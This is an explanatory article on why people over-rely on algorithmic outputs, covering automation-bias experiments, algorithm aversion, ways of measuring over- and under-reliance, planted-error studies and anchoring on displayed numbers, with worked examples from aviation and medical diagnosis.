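# Why people over-rely on algorithmic outputs, and how display design changes it

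## What over-reliance on algorithmic outputs is

Over-reliance on an algorithmic output means following the output when it is wrong, or giving it more weight than its accuracy warrants. The output may be a prediction, an alarm, a written answer or a risk score (a number expressing the predicted chance or rank of a bad outcome). The person who sees it usually has other information and makes the final decision, so it is up to them to catch the machine's mistakes, but they often fail to. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports harms from this failure ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

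Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from flight-simulator experiments of the 1990s. In one of them, professional pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays very like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the trip, the crew-alerting screen showed a false message that an engine was on fire, and each pilot had to decide whether to shut the engine down. The experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flight that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

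Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Yet they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. So they knew the rule but did not apply it. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world* (2009), Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist who helped run the experiments, describes a "phantom memory" effect in which pilots justified the shutdown by recalling several indicators of fire that had not been present.

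### The main terms

Over-reliance includes acting on a wrong output, called a *commission error*, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it, called an *omission error*. For example, software on a hospital ward might estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and sound an alert when the risk is high. A doctor who starts treatment on a false alert, despite contrary evidence in the patient's chart, makes a commission error. If the software misses a patient who is getting worse, a nurse who also misses the patient because no alert sounded makes an omission error.

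*Under-reliance* is the opposite mistake, rejecting an output when it is right or weighting it less than its accuracy warrants. A doctor who dismisses a correct sepsis alert because last week's was false may be under-relying on the software. (Crossing right and wrong outputs with accepting and rejecting them gives a table of four outcomes, which experimenters use to count both mistakes.)

*Automation bias* is a way of deciding that can lead to either kind of over-reliance error. Mosier defines it as using automated information as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A doctor who reads the risk score instead of the chart shows automation bias even when the score is right. *Complacency* is checking less often than the software's failure rate and the stakes would justify, as a nurse might when looking in on patients. Checking rarely may be sensible if the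 software almost never fails and a miss would do little harm.

In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experimental studies with 19,774 participants, Romeo and Conti (2025) treat complacency and automation bias as interchangeable, but note that the literature is divided on whether they are distinct. The distinction is still useful for design, since staff on a ward can show complacency in how rarely they look at the monitors and automation bias in how they handle an alert. Researchers also disagree about whether automation bias comes from excessive trust or a mental shortcut, a dispute that *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses.

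### The flight-simulator experiments

The high error rate in the engine-fire case doesn't show that the automated aid caused the errors, because pilots also miss things without computers. Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran an experiment with Mosier and Mark Burdick to test whether such aids cause errors, and gave the detailed results in a final report to NASA, *Automation*.

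Eighty undergraduates worked at a screen with four quadrants. In one, they used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. In another, they watched a map and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint. In a third, they watched gauges and pressed a button when a needle entered a red zone. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid in the fourth quadrant, which announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, and that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

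Each student faced 100 events over eight trials, each lasting a little more than eight minutes. The aid handled 88 of the events correctly. It gave no message for six events, although the gauges or the map showed that a response was needed. For another six, it recommended an action that the gauges or the map contradicted.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
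| Wrong directions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the silent events, which were identical for both groups and came with no prompt for either, students with the aid missed about thirteen times as many as students without it. Wrong directions from the aid led to even more errors. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

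Over the whole session, the students with the aid did better than those without it, as the bottom row shows. They gained about eleven correct responses on the ordinary events and lost about six on the events where the aid failed. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), the published paper, states in its abstract that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, but in the NASA report's totals this is true only for the events where the aid failed. People can therefore over-rely on an aid and still be better off for having it. Whether they are depends on how often the aid fails and how serious each failure is. This experiment counted every event equally, but in a cockpit a needless engine shutdown is much worse than a late button press at a waypoint.

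The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of events, and they guessed 81%. They also underestimated how often its directions were correct, by about the same margin, so a simple overestimate of the aid's reliability does not explain their over-reliance. Students tended to make more errors if they believed the aid made their responses more accurate, or felt that it let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The correlations ran from 0.44 to 0.66. They can't show whether the beliefs or the errors came first, because the students answered these questions after the task, when those who had relied on the aid most would have had reason to report such beliefs. Students with the aid tracked the target no better and found the session no easier than those without it, so the aid did not free up capacity for other work.

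A follow-up with 144 students tested some remedies. Skitka had some students work alone and others in pairs, added the word "Verify" to the aid's messages for half of the crews, and varied the training. On average, crews still missed 1.85 of the six silent events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong directions. Neither a second crew member nor the on-screen prompt made a measurable difference, and telling people that they must verify every direction didn't significantly help. Crews whose training described the two kinds of error and how to prevent them followed fewer wrong directions, an average of 2.59 compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but this training didn't reduce omission errors.

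These were students doing an unfamiliar task for course credit, with an aid that failed on 12 of 100 events, so their error rates can't be assumed to apply to an airliner. But work with professional pilots suggests that training and experience don't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe an experiment in which trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of the manipulation, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, and careful pilots may just be more likely to feel accountable.

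### When people rely too little

People sometimes reject a computer's output, so over-reliance alone can't explain how they respond to algorithms. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people, many of whom turned down a model that performed better than they did.

In the basic version, participants acted as a business-school admissions officer. They read eight facts about a past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast how the applicant had ranked among classmates. A statistical model made the same forecasts from the same facts. In the first stage, some participants saw how the model did on 15 applicants, some saw how they did themselves, some saw both and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten more applicants. The bonus was a dollar for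 each forecast within five percentiles of the applicant's actual rank.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in every study. The humans made 15–29% more error than the model on the student task and 90–97% more on a task about airline passenger numbers. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 saw the model outperform the human. Those 610 also chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

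Lower confidence in the model may explain this. In the first study, on a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen the model's. Seeing their own, larger errors barely lowered people's confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The effect also appeared when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgement can't fully explain it.

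The aversion probably looked stronger than it would be in daily use because participants had to take the model's forecasts for all the remaining rounds or for none. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), the same three researchers found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm than when they were told it came from a person. In one task, participants estimated someone's weight, saw the advice and could then revise their estimate. They moved 45% of the way towards the advice when they thought it came from a computer and 30% when they thought it came from a person, according to *People's opinions are given less attention than machine advice*, a summary by the fact-checking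 site Mimikama. Researchers call this share the weight of advice. The preference weakened when participants chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

Algorithm appreciation is not the same as over-reliance, because whether a shift toward advice is too large or too small depends on how good the advice is. If an adviser is as accurate as you are and makes independent mistakes, the best policy is to move halfway toward the adviser's estimate, so a shift of 45% could be slightly too small.

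Later work has mostly tried to identify when people prefer algorithms and when they prefer humans. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that, by MIT Sloan's account, covers more than 160 studies and over 80,000 participants. It proposes that people prefer AI when they both think it more capable than a human at the task and see no need for personal treatment, and otherwise prefer the human. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results on consumers and found a small average aversion to AI (a standardised difference of −0.21), which varied with the domain and with how researchers labelled the AI. They also argue that consumer resistance is changing fast and is often a product of study methods. *In Praise of Computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across diverse settings split about evenly.

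General preferences of this sort are weak evidence of what someone will do with a particular output when busy. Skitka's students had been warned about the aid, thought it less reliable than it was, and followed its wrong directions anyway. Dietvorst's participants rejected a model that outperformed them. The most likely reason for the contrast is the kind of decision each group faced. Dietvorst's participants made one deliberate choice, soon after seeing the model's errors and with no other task to attend to. Skitka's students decided event by event while they steered, and checking the aid meant looking away from the target. The same person could plausibly distrust a system in general and still accept most of what it shows.

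### From output to action

What happens on the busy afternoon breaks down into steps, and different things can go wrong at each.

1. The display draws attention. Colour, contrast, movement and sound make some items more salient than others, and people tend to look at those first.
2. The person reads the output. The same prediction can leave a different impression as a percentage, a word or a red band, and Mosier argues that pictorial cockpit displays invite a quick, intuitive reading of data that need analysis.
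3. The person weighs it against what else they know. Here a number already seen can pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring, and the system's stated confidence and the person's own certainty can change how far they move.
4. The person decides whether to check. Checking takes effort, and it seems less necessary when the system is usually right or when someone else appears to be responsible.
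5. The person acts. With more cases than time, a ranking or an alarm can also settle which case they deal with first.

The final action rarely shows which step failed. A student who pressed the wrong button in Skitka's experiment may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and believed the aid instead. A clearer gauge might help in the first case but would do little in the second.

Omission errors involve fewer steps than commission errors because there is no output to evaluate. When the system gives no alert, the person assumes that all is well and may never consider checking. That may be why the training that reduced commission errors did not reduce omission errors.

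## How over-reliance is measured

Researchers need cases with known right answers to count over-reliance. The table shows the four possible outcomes for a hypothetical user of a model that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The model is right in 80 of 100 cases.

| | User followed the output | User rejected the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
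| Output wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The *over-reliance rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the user followed, here 14 of 20, or 70%. The *under-reliance rate* is the share of right outputs that the user rejected, here 4 of 80, or 5%. Because there are only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong output always chooses the right one. The user therefore decided 76 + 6 = 82 cases correctly, compared with 80 for the model alone.

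This user followed 14 of the model's mistakes, which was most of them, and still did better than the model. Each of the 14 was an over-reliance error, but the 70% over-reliance rate doesn't show that the user gave the model more weight than its accuracy warranted, because the user didn't know in advance which outputs were wrong. If the user had been more sceptical and rejected another 26 of the 90 accepted outputs at random, they would have caught about 4 more mistakes but also rejected about 22 right answers. The over-reliance rate would have dropped to 50%, and accuracy to 64%.

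Schoeffer and colleagues' *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* shows that people can become more accurate by following an AI more often, even if they get no better at telling when it is wrong. It also shows that two changes to a system can raise accuracy by the same amount, one by making people follow the AI more and the other by making them follow it less. Researchers therefore can't infer a change in reliance from a change in accuracy, or the reverse.

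### What a first judgement adds

The four-cell table records whether the person's answer matched the output, but the two can match without any influence. If a doctor would have missed a tumour anyway, and the software misses it too, the case counts as over-reliance although the software changed nothing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, make this objection to studies that count only agreement. The usual solution is to have people answer alone, show them the output, and let them revise. (With numerical estimates, the same procedure gives the weight of advice.)

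Suppose the user in the example did this, and the user's first answers differed from the model's in 30 cases. The model was right in 18 of those and the user in 12. They agreed in the other 70 cases, and both were wrong in 8 of those. So 8 of the 14 wrong outputs that the user "followed" were shared mistakes. The user gave up a right answer for a wrong one in only the other 6.

Medical researchers call it a *negative consultation* when wrong advice overturns a right judgement, and a *positive consultation* when right advice corrects a wrong one. The user had 14 positive consultations and 6 negative ones, so the number of right answers rose from 74 to 82.

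In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to each estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a model's estimate on the screen. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. Of the 560 aided estimates, 38 (7%) were negative consultations, in which an expert who had been right alone was wrong with the model's estimate, and 29 were positive consultations, in which the reverse happened. Earlier medical studies had found negative consultation rates of 6–11%.

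By that count, the model did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the model, off by about 12 percentage points on average instead of about 14. Both can be true because a slip from 26% to 24% crosses the threshold, while a correction from 90% to 70% does not.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had little to do with the model. People who judge the same image twice, two weeks apart, sometimes disagree with themselves, and near the threshold a small shift in judgment is enough to reverse a decision. A group that judged twice without the model would have shown how often this happens, but the experiment had none.

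Asking for the revised answer in the same session reduces this problem. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment that did this. After AI feedback, participants' accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. But people who have just committed to an answer may be more inclined to defend it than people who see the output first, as many users do at work.

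A lung pathology trial shows how much measured over-reliance can depend on people's unaided judgement. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, had eight pathologists each diagnose 658 cases with and without an AI model, four weeks apart, which gave 5,264 pairs of readings. The model was wrong in 120 of the aided readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong output, an over-reliance rate of 77.5%.

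But in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist also got the case wrong without the model. Only 12 were right without it and wrong with it. Overall, accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. (Half the pathologists had the model in the first round, so the unaided reading was not always the earlier one, though the researchers found no sign that the order mattered.)

Under-reliance probably led to more wrong diagnoses in this trial than over-reliance did, despite the 77.5% figure. The pathologists made roughly 435 errors with the model's help, and in about 340 of them the model had displayed the right answer. The model was right in nearly 98% of the readings, so the pathologists would have made fewer errors by accepting every output.

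### Comparing the user with a rational agent

Even when a person's first judgement is on record, it isn't obvious how often they should have followed the model. Guo, Wu and colleagues work this out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker.

They look only at cases where the person's first answer differs from the model's, because "following" has no clear meaning when the two agree. The *reliance level* is the share of these cases where the person switches to the model's answer. For the invented user it is 20 of 30, or 67%.

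One way to measure over-reliance is to compare a person with an ideal decision-maker, a rational agent that sees the case, the person's first answer and the model's output. The agent knows how often the person and the model are right in similar cases, and picks whichever of the two answers is more likely to be right. A person who follows the model more often than the agent does is over-relying, and a person who follows it less often is under-relying.

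The size of the mistake depends on four scores:

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the score from always using the model or always using the person's first answers, whichever is better.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the rational agent's score.
- *B* is the person's actual score.
- *R*ₘ is the best score the rational agent could get if it had to follow the model in the same share of disagreements as the person did.

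The gap between the benchmark and the person then splits into two parts, each expressed as a fraction of what there was to gain over the baseline:

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ₘ) / (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*R*ₘ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose that 10 of the 30 disagreements were about blurred scans, and that the model was right on two of these and the user on eight. The other 20 were about sharp scans, and the model was right on 16. The rational agent would keep the user's answer on blurred scans and take the model's on sharp ones.

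| | Answers matching one of the 20 wrong outputs | Answers differing from one of the 80 right outputs | Correct, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's first answers | 8 (40%) | 18 (22.5%) | 74 |
| Model alone | 20 (100%) | 0 | 80 |
| User with the model | 14 (70%) | 4 (5%) | 82 |
| Rational agent | 12 (60%) | 2 (2.5%) | 86 |

The baseline is 80 correct answers and the benchmark is 86, so the user could have gained six but gained only two. The rational agent also follows the model in 20 of the 30 disagreements, so the user's reliance level was right and the reliance loss is zero. The whole shortfall is discrimination loss, (86 − 82) / 6, or 67%. Even the rational agent's answers match 60% of the model's wrong outputs, because the agent cannot detect mistakes that the user and the model share, and because the model is still more likely than the user to be right on sharp scans. The user's unaided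 answers match the fewest wrong outputs but are the least accurate.

The right remedy depends on why someone over-relies on the model. A person who misjudges the model's accuracy might only need to see its track record, while one who knows the track record but can't spot the weak outputs needs better information about each case, or more reason to study it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues applied the method to three published experiments. In one, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone, but adding explanations of the model's answers did not detectably improve their performance. Bansal's team suspected that the explanations encouraged over-reliance. In the reanalysis, people did follow the model more often than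 the rational agent would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, so a general warning to trust the model less would probably have helped little.

In an experiment by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The model was so much better at this than the participants that accepting all its answers worked better than nearly any other way they used it. Even the rational agent could gain little from the participants' first answers. An experiment like this can hardly show a person and a model doing better together than the model alone, however good the display is.

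The third experiment, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, tested whether asking people for a first answer changes the result. Some participants predicted a defendant's chance of re-arrest before seeing the model's prediction, while others saw the prediction straight away. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues think this finding should be re-examined, because the best attainable scores differed between the two groups.

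The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, because there is no record of how often the model is right on cases like it. The rational agent's score comes out too high if the researcher lets it treat each known outcome as predictable, and too low if the researcher groups similar cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues mainly report the high estimate, and say their conclusions held when they grouped the cases. The rational agent also spends no time or effort, so some of a real person's discrimination loss may come from skipping checks that weren't worth making.

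### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people how far they trust a system measures their attitude rather than their behaviour, though it is much easier than collecting two judgements on every case. Ibrahim and colleagues note that trust and over-reliance don't rise and fall together, because people also follow a system to save time or reduce their workload. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability but still followed most of its wrong directions.

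Trust ratings also don't show whether reliance was appropriate. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of measurement methods, points out that a person may report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Someone else may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Neither rating shows what the person did when the system was wrong.

Asking people what they plan to do is only a little closer to measuring behaviour. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compares a chatbot with a dashboard for industrial decisions, measures "intended reliance", or how willing participants said they were to rely on the system in later tasks. Such answers may help predict whether people will choose to use a tool, but they can't show whether users will catch its mistakes.

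### What researchers measure in practice

Raees and Papangelis found 22 experiments, most of them published from 2023 to 2025, that measured over-reliance or under-reliance through behaviour. The experiments used three different measures. Ten used the four-cell approach. Another ten counted only cases in which either the person's first answer or the advice was correct, but not both. The remaining two measured whether the technology's influence left people better or worse off than if they had kept their first judgement.

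The choice can change the result enormously. The invented user's behaviour gives four different figures, all of which a researcher could reasonably present as the rate of over-reliance or automation bias:

| What the researcher counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed, among all wrong outputs | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Right first answers overturned, among those that met wrong advice | 6 of 12 | 50% |
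| Right first answers overturned, among all disagreements | 6 of 30 | 20% |
| Right first answers overturned, among all cases | 6 of 100 | 6% |

Rosbach and colleagues used the last of these measures, so their 7% can't be compared directly with the lung trial's 77.5%. On the same measure, the lung trial's figure is 12 of 5,264, or 0.2%.

Twenty of the 22 studies had people give a judgement before seeing the AI's output, so most of them can distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it. The choice of participants is a greater weakness, because twenty studies used lay people, mostly paid online workers, and in 45% of the studies the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven studies simulated the AI. More studies reported an over-reliance rate (13) than an under-reliance rate (8), which makes it easy to overlook a problem like the one in the lung trial.

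Nearly all these measures assume that each output is either right or wrong. A chatbot's answer may be partly right, or may offer arguments for two options without choosing between them. In a long conversation, there may also be no first judgement from the user to record. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the text users keep, whether they open the cited sources, and whether they achieve their goal.

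Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, tried the first of these ideas with 47 people who wrote about an O. Henry short story, with or without an AI suggestion on screen. They scored every text for its similarity to the suggestion, including texts by people who hadn't seen it, because two people writing about the same story will overlap somewhat. Seeing a complete AI answer made people's writing more like it in wording and sentiment. The suggestions contained no planted mistakes, and borrowing from a good suggestion may be sensible, so the scores measure influence but not whether it was excessive.

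### The trouble with planted errors

Accurate models rarely fail, so researchers who wait for natural mistakes need many cases. The lung trial produced only 120 wrong outputs in more than 5,000 readings. Some researchers therefore write the outputs themselves and make a fixed number of them wrong.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The review warns against applying these numbers directly to practice.

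One reason to interpret these measurements cautiously is the high rate of planted errors. If people follow 70% of wrong outputs, they make 21 bad decisions per 100 cases when the system is wrong 30% of the time, but one or two when it is wrong 2% of the time.

However, the 70% may itself depend on how often the system is wrong. People who often see mistakes have reason to become wary, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of doctors' prescribing software, notes that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. An experiment in which the system is often wrong could therefore exaggerate how many bad decisions a system will cause, while understating how likely people are to follow any one mistake. There is no reason to expect these two distortions to cancel out.

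Measured over-reliance also depends on which cases the model gets wrong. In the lung trial, most of the mistakes that pathologists shared with the model were on cases they also got wrong without it. An experimenter who plants errors on easy cases will get more negative consultations, because people would otherwise have been right, though errors that are too blatant could lead to fewer. The mammogram readers saw a suggestion with every image, so we can't tell from the results how many of their errors they would have made anyway.

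Rosbach and colleagues used a working model so that its mistakes would be realistic. But they had trained it on one set of breast-cancer images and also tested it on images from other collections, and it was highly accurate on only about half of the images in the experiment. Its mistakes were natural, but far more frequent than a hospital would be likely to tolerate. Planted errors are still useful for comparing two displays if both groups see the same ones, but the rate at which people follow them poorly predicts what the same people would do with a system that fails once a month.

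## Anchoring: how a displayed number pulls a judgement

Anchoring happens when a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in 1974 with a rigged wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel, asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

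The wheel had nothing to do with the UN, so any effect its number had on people's estimates was a mistake. A model's output usually contains some real information, which makes its effect harder to judge. A pathologist who sees "60%" beside a tissue image, or a teacher who sees that software rates an essay 60% likely to be AI-written, may be right to move their own estimate towards that number. To show over-reliance, a researcher has to know how far people moved their estimates and how far they should have moved them.

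### Why a number pulls

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number, adjust in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later argued that people stop at the first value that seems plausible. A pathologist who thinks 60% looks too high might work down to 50% and stop there, although 35% would have seemed just as plausible if they had started from a lower number and worked up.

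Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed selective recall instead. To decide whether a number could be right, people look for evidence that fits it, and they still have that evidence in mind when they make their own estimate. The pathologist checks whether the tissue could be 60% tumour, notices the dense clusters of tumour cells, and pays less attention to the normal cells between them. In one of Mussweiler and Strack's experiments, people who had just considered a high price for the average German car were quicker to recognise words associated with expensive cars.

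The two explanations suggest different remedies. More time and effort should help if people stop adjusting too soon, but may do little if they use it to think of evidence that fits the number. In that case they need to look for reasons why the number might be wrong. Mussweiler and Strack found that a suggested price swayed car experts less when the experimenter asked them for arguments against it. Both processes probably occur, and a shift in someone's estimate towards a number isn't enough to tell which one caused it.

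A model's output can also prompt a useful second look. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some said the AI had highlighted a finding they had overlooked, and a similar share said they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI.

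### Measuring the pull

The usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 70 and settles on 55, the weight given to the advice is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is negative if they moved away from the advice and above 1 if they overshot it. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice.

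In the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. General practitioners who saw an AI's cancer-risk estimates moved 54% of the way. Neither figure by itself shows whether people moved too far.

### How far a person should move

Suppose a person's estimates have a root-mean-square error of *h* and the model's have a root-mean-square error of *a*, and that neither leans systematically high or low. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and close to 1 if they tend to make the same mistakes on the same cases.

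A person who gives the advice a weight of *w* ends up with (1 − *w*) times their own error plus *w* times the model's error. The average squared error is then:

(1 − *w*)²*h*² + *w*²*a*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rha*

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, differentiate with respect to *w* and set the result to zero:

−2(1 − *w*)*h*² + 2*wa*² + 2(1 − 2*w*)*rha* = 0

Solving for *w* gives the best weight:

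*w* = (*h*² − *rha*) / (*h*² + *a*² − 2*rha*)

With *h* = 20, *a* = 10 and unrelated errors, this is 400 / 500 = 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 300 / 300 = 1.

| Person's error (*h*) | Model's error (*a*) | Correlation (*r*) | Best weight | Error at the best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.7 |
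| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.2 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 10.0 |

A high weight can therefore be correct. In the top row, someone who moves halfway to the model's number has an error of 11.2, which is worse than copying the model. In the bottom row, moving even 30% of the way is over-reliance, because it raises the person's error from 10 to 11.3.

The weight in the second row is 1.0 because, with those numbers, the person's error amounts to the model's error plus some unrelated noise. A second opinion usually helps, but here the person's first estimate adds nothing to the model's.

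The formula gives one weight for all cases, but a real model is more accurate on some than on others. Someone who always uses the best average weight will move too far toward the model's estimate when it is badly wrong and not far enough when it is almost exactly right.

### Pathologists and tumour-cell percentages

The pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues is a good test of anchoring because the experts and the model both gave percentages. Experts reversed a correct judgement in 7% of the aided estimates, but this counts only changes that crossed the 25% threshold. In a regression across all 560 aided estimates, the expert's own estimate from two weeks earlier had a weight of 0.55 and the model's number had a weight of 0.44.

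A weight of 0.44 on the model's number isn't obviously too high. It would be the best weight if the model's errors were unrelated to the experts' and typically about 13% larger. The experts' estimates improved with the model's help. But the experts moved towards the model's number even when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, though less strongly than when it was closer.

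The 0.44 probably overstates the pull of the displayed number. The experts looked at each image again in the second round, and both their new estimates and the model's number tend to follow the true percentage. The regression would therefore have given the model some weight even if the experts had never seen its number.

For half the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They gave the model's number a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Insufficient adjustment could explain the greater weight, since adjusting takes time. But the experts' unaided estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, which could by itself have led them to rely more on the model. Earlier research on time pressure and anchoring had mixed results. Reversals were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 in 280 estimates each. In those cases, the experts missed the true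 value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 percentage points without it, but with so few reversals, that difference could be chance.

More experienced experts changed their estimates less after seeing the model's number. On a reliance scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.51, reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (from under 5 years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15). However, the scale doesn't account for direction. An expert who goes from 40% to 25% when the model displays 70% has moved away from the advice but still scores 0.25. Experts who give more consistent answers would therefore tend to score lower even if the model influenced everyone equally. Moving less also helps only when the model's estimate is worse than the expert's own.

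### Counting the same evidence twice

People can judge a model's accuracy correctly and still combine its output with their own view badly, because they overlook how much evidence the two share. If the person and the model are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, so someone who ignores the correlation still chooses the right weight. But they will be too confident in the result. In the table's fourth row, they would expect an error of 7.1 when the actual error is 8.7.

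Mistaking an AI's agreement for independent evidence can lead to the wrong probability. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and puts the chance of disease at 80%, and an AI also gives 80%. If their evidence were independent, each would multiply the odds of disease by four, giving odds of 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if the AI's figure comes from the same shadow, its agreement adds little, and the estimate should stay near 80%.

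Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, reported that professional radiologists make this mistake while also giving AI too little weight. In their experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the X-ray. It was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured against the combined opinion of five specialists.

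Seeing the AI's probability reduced the average gap between the radiologist's figure and the AI's by 18%, but it didn't make the radiologists more accurate on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their error by 4%, so they were able to use information that the AI lacked.

An August 2026 version of the paper estimates how the radiologists combined the two sources. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add up:

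final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (radiologist's own log-odds)

A rational radiologist who counted only what the AI added would have *b* = *d* = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88. (These can't be compared directly with a weight of advice, which divides a fixed total between the person and the adviser.)

The radiologists did worse when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range, and better when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. Giving the AI too little weight can't by itself explain why it failed to help, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. The formula reproduced this pattern of gains and losses only when it treated the AI's evidence as unrelated to what the radiologist had already seen in the same image.

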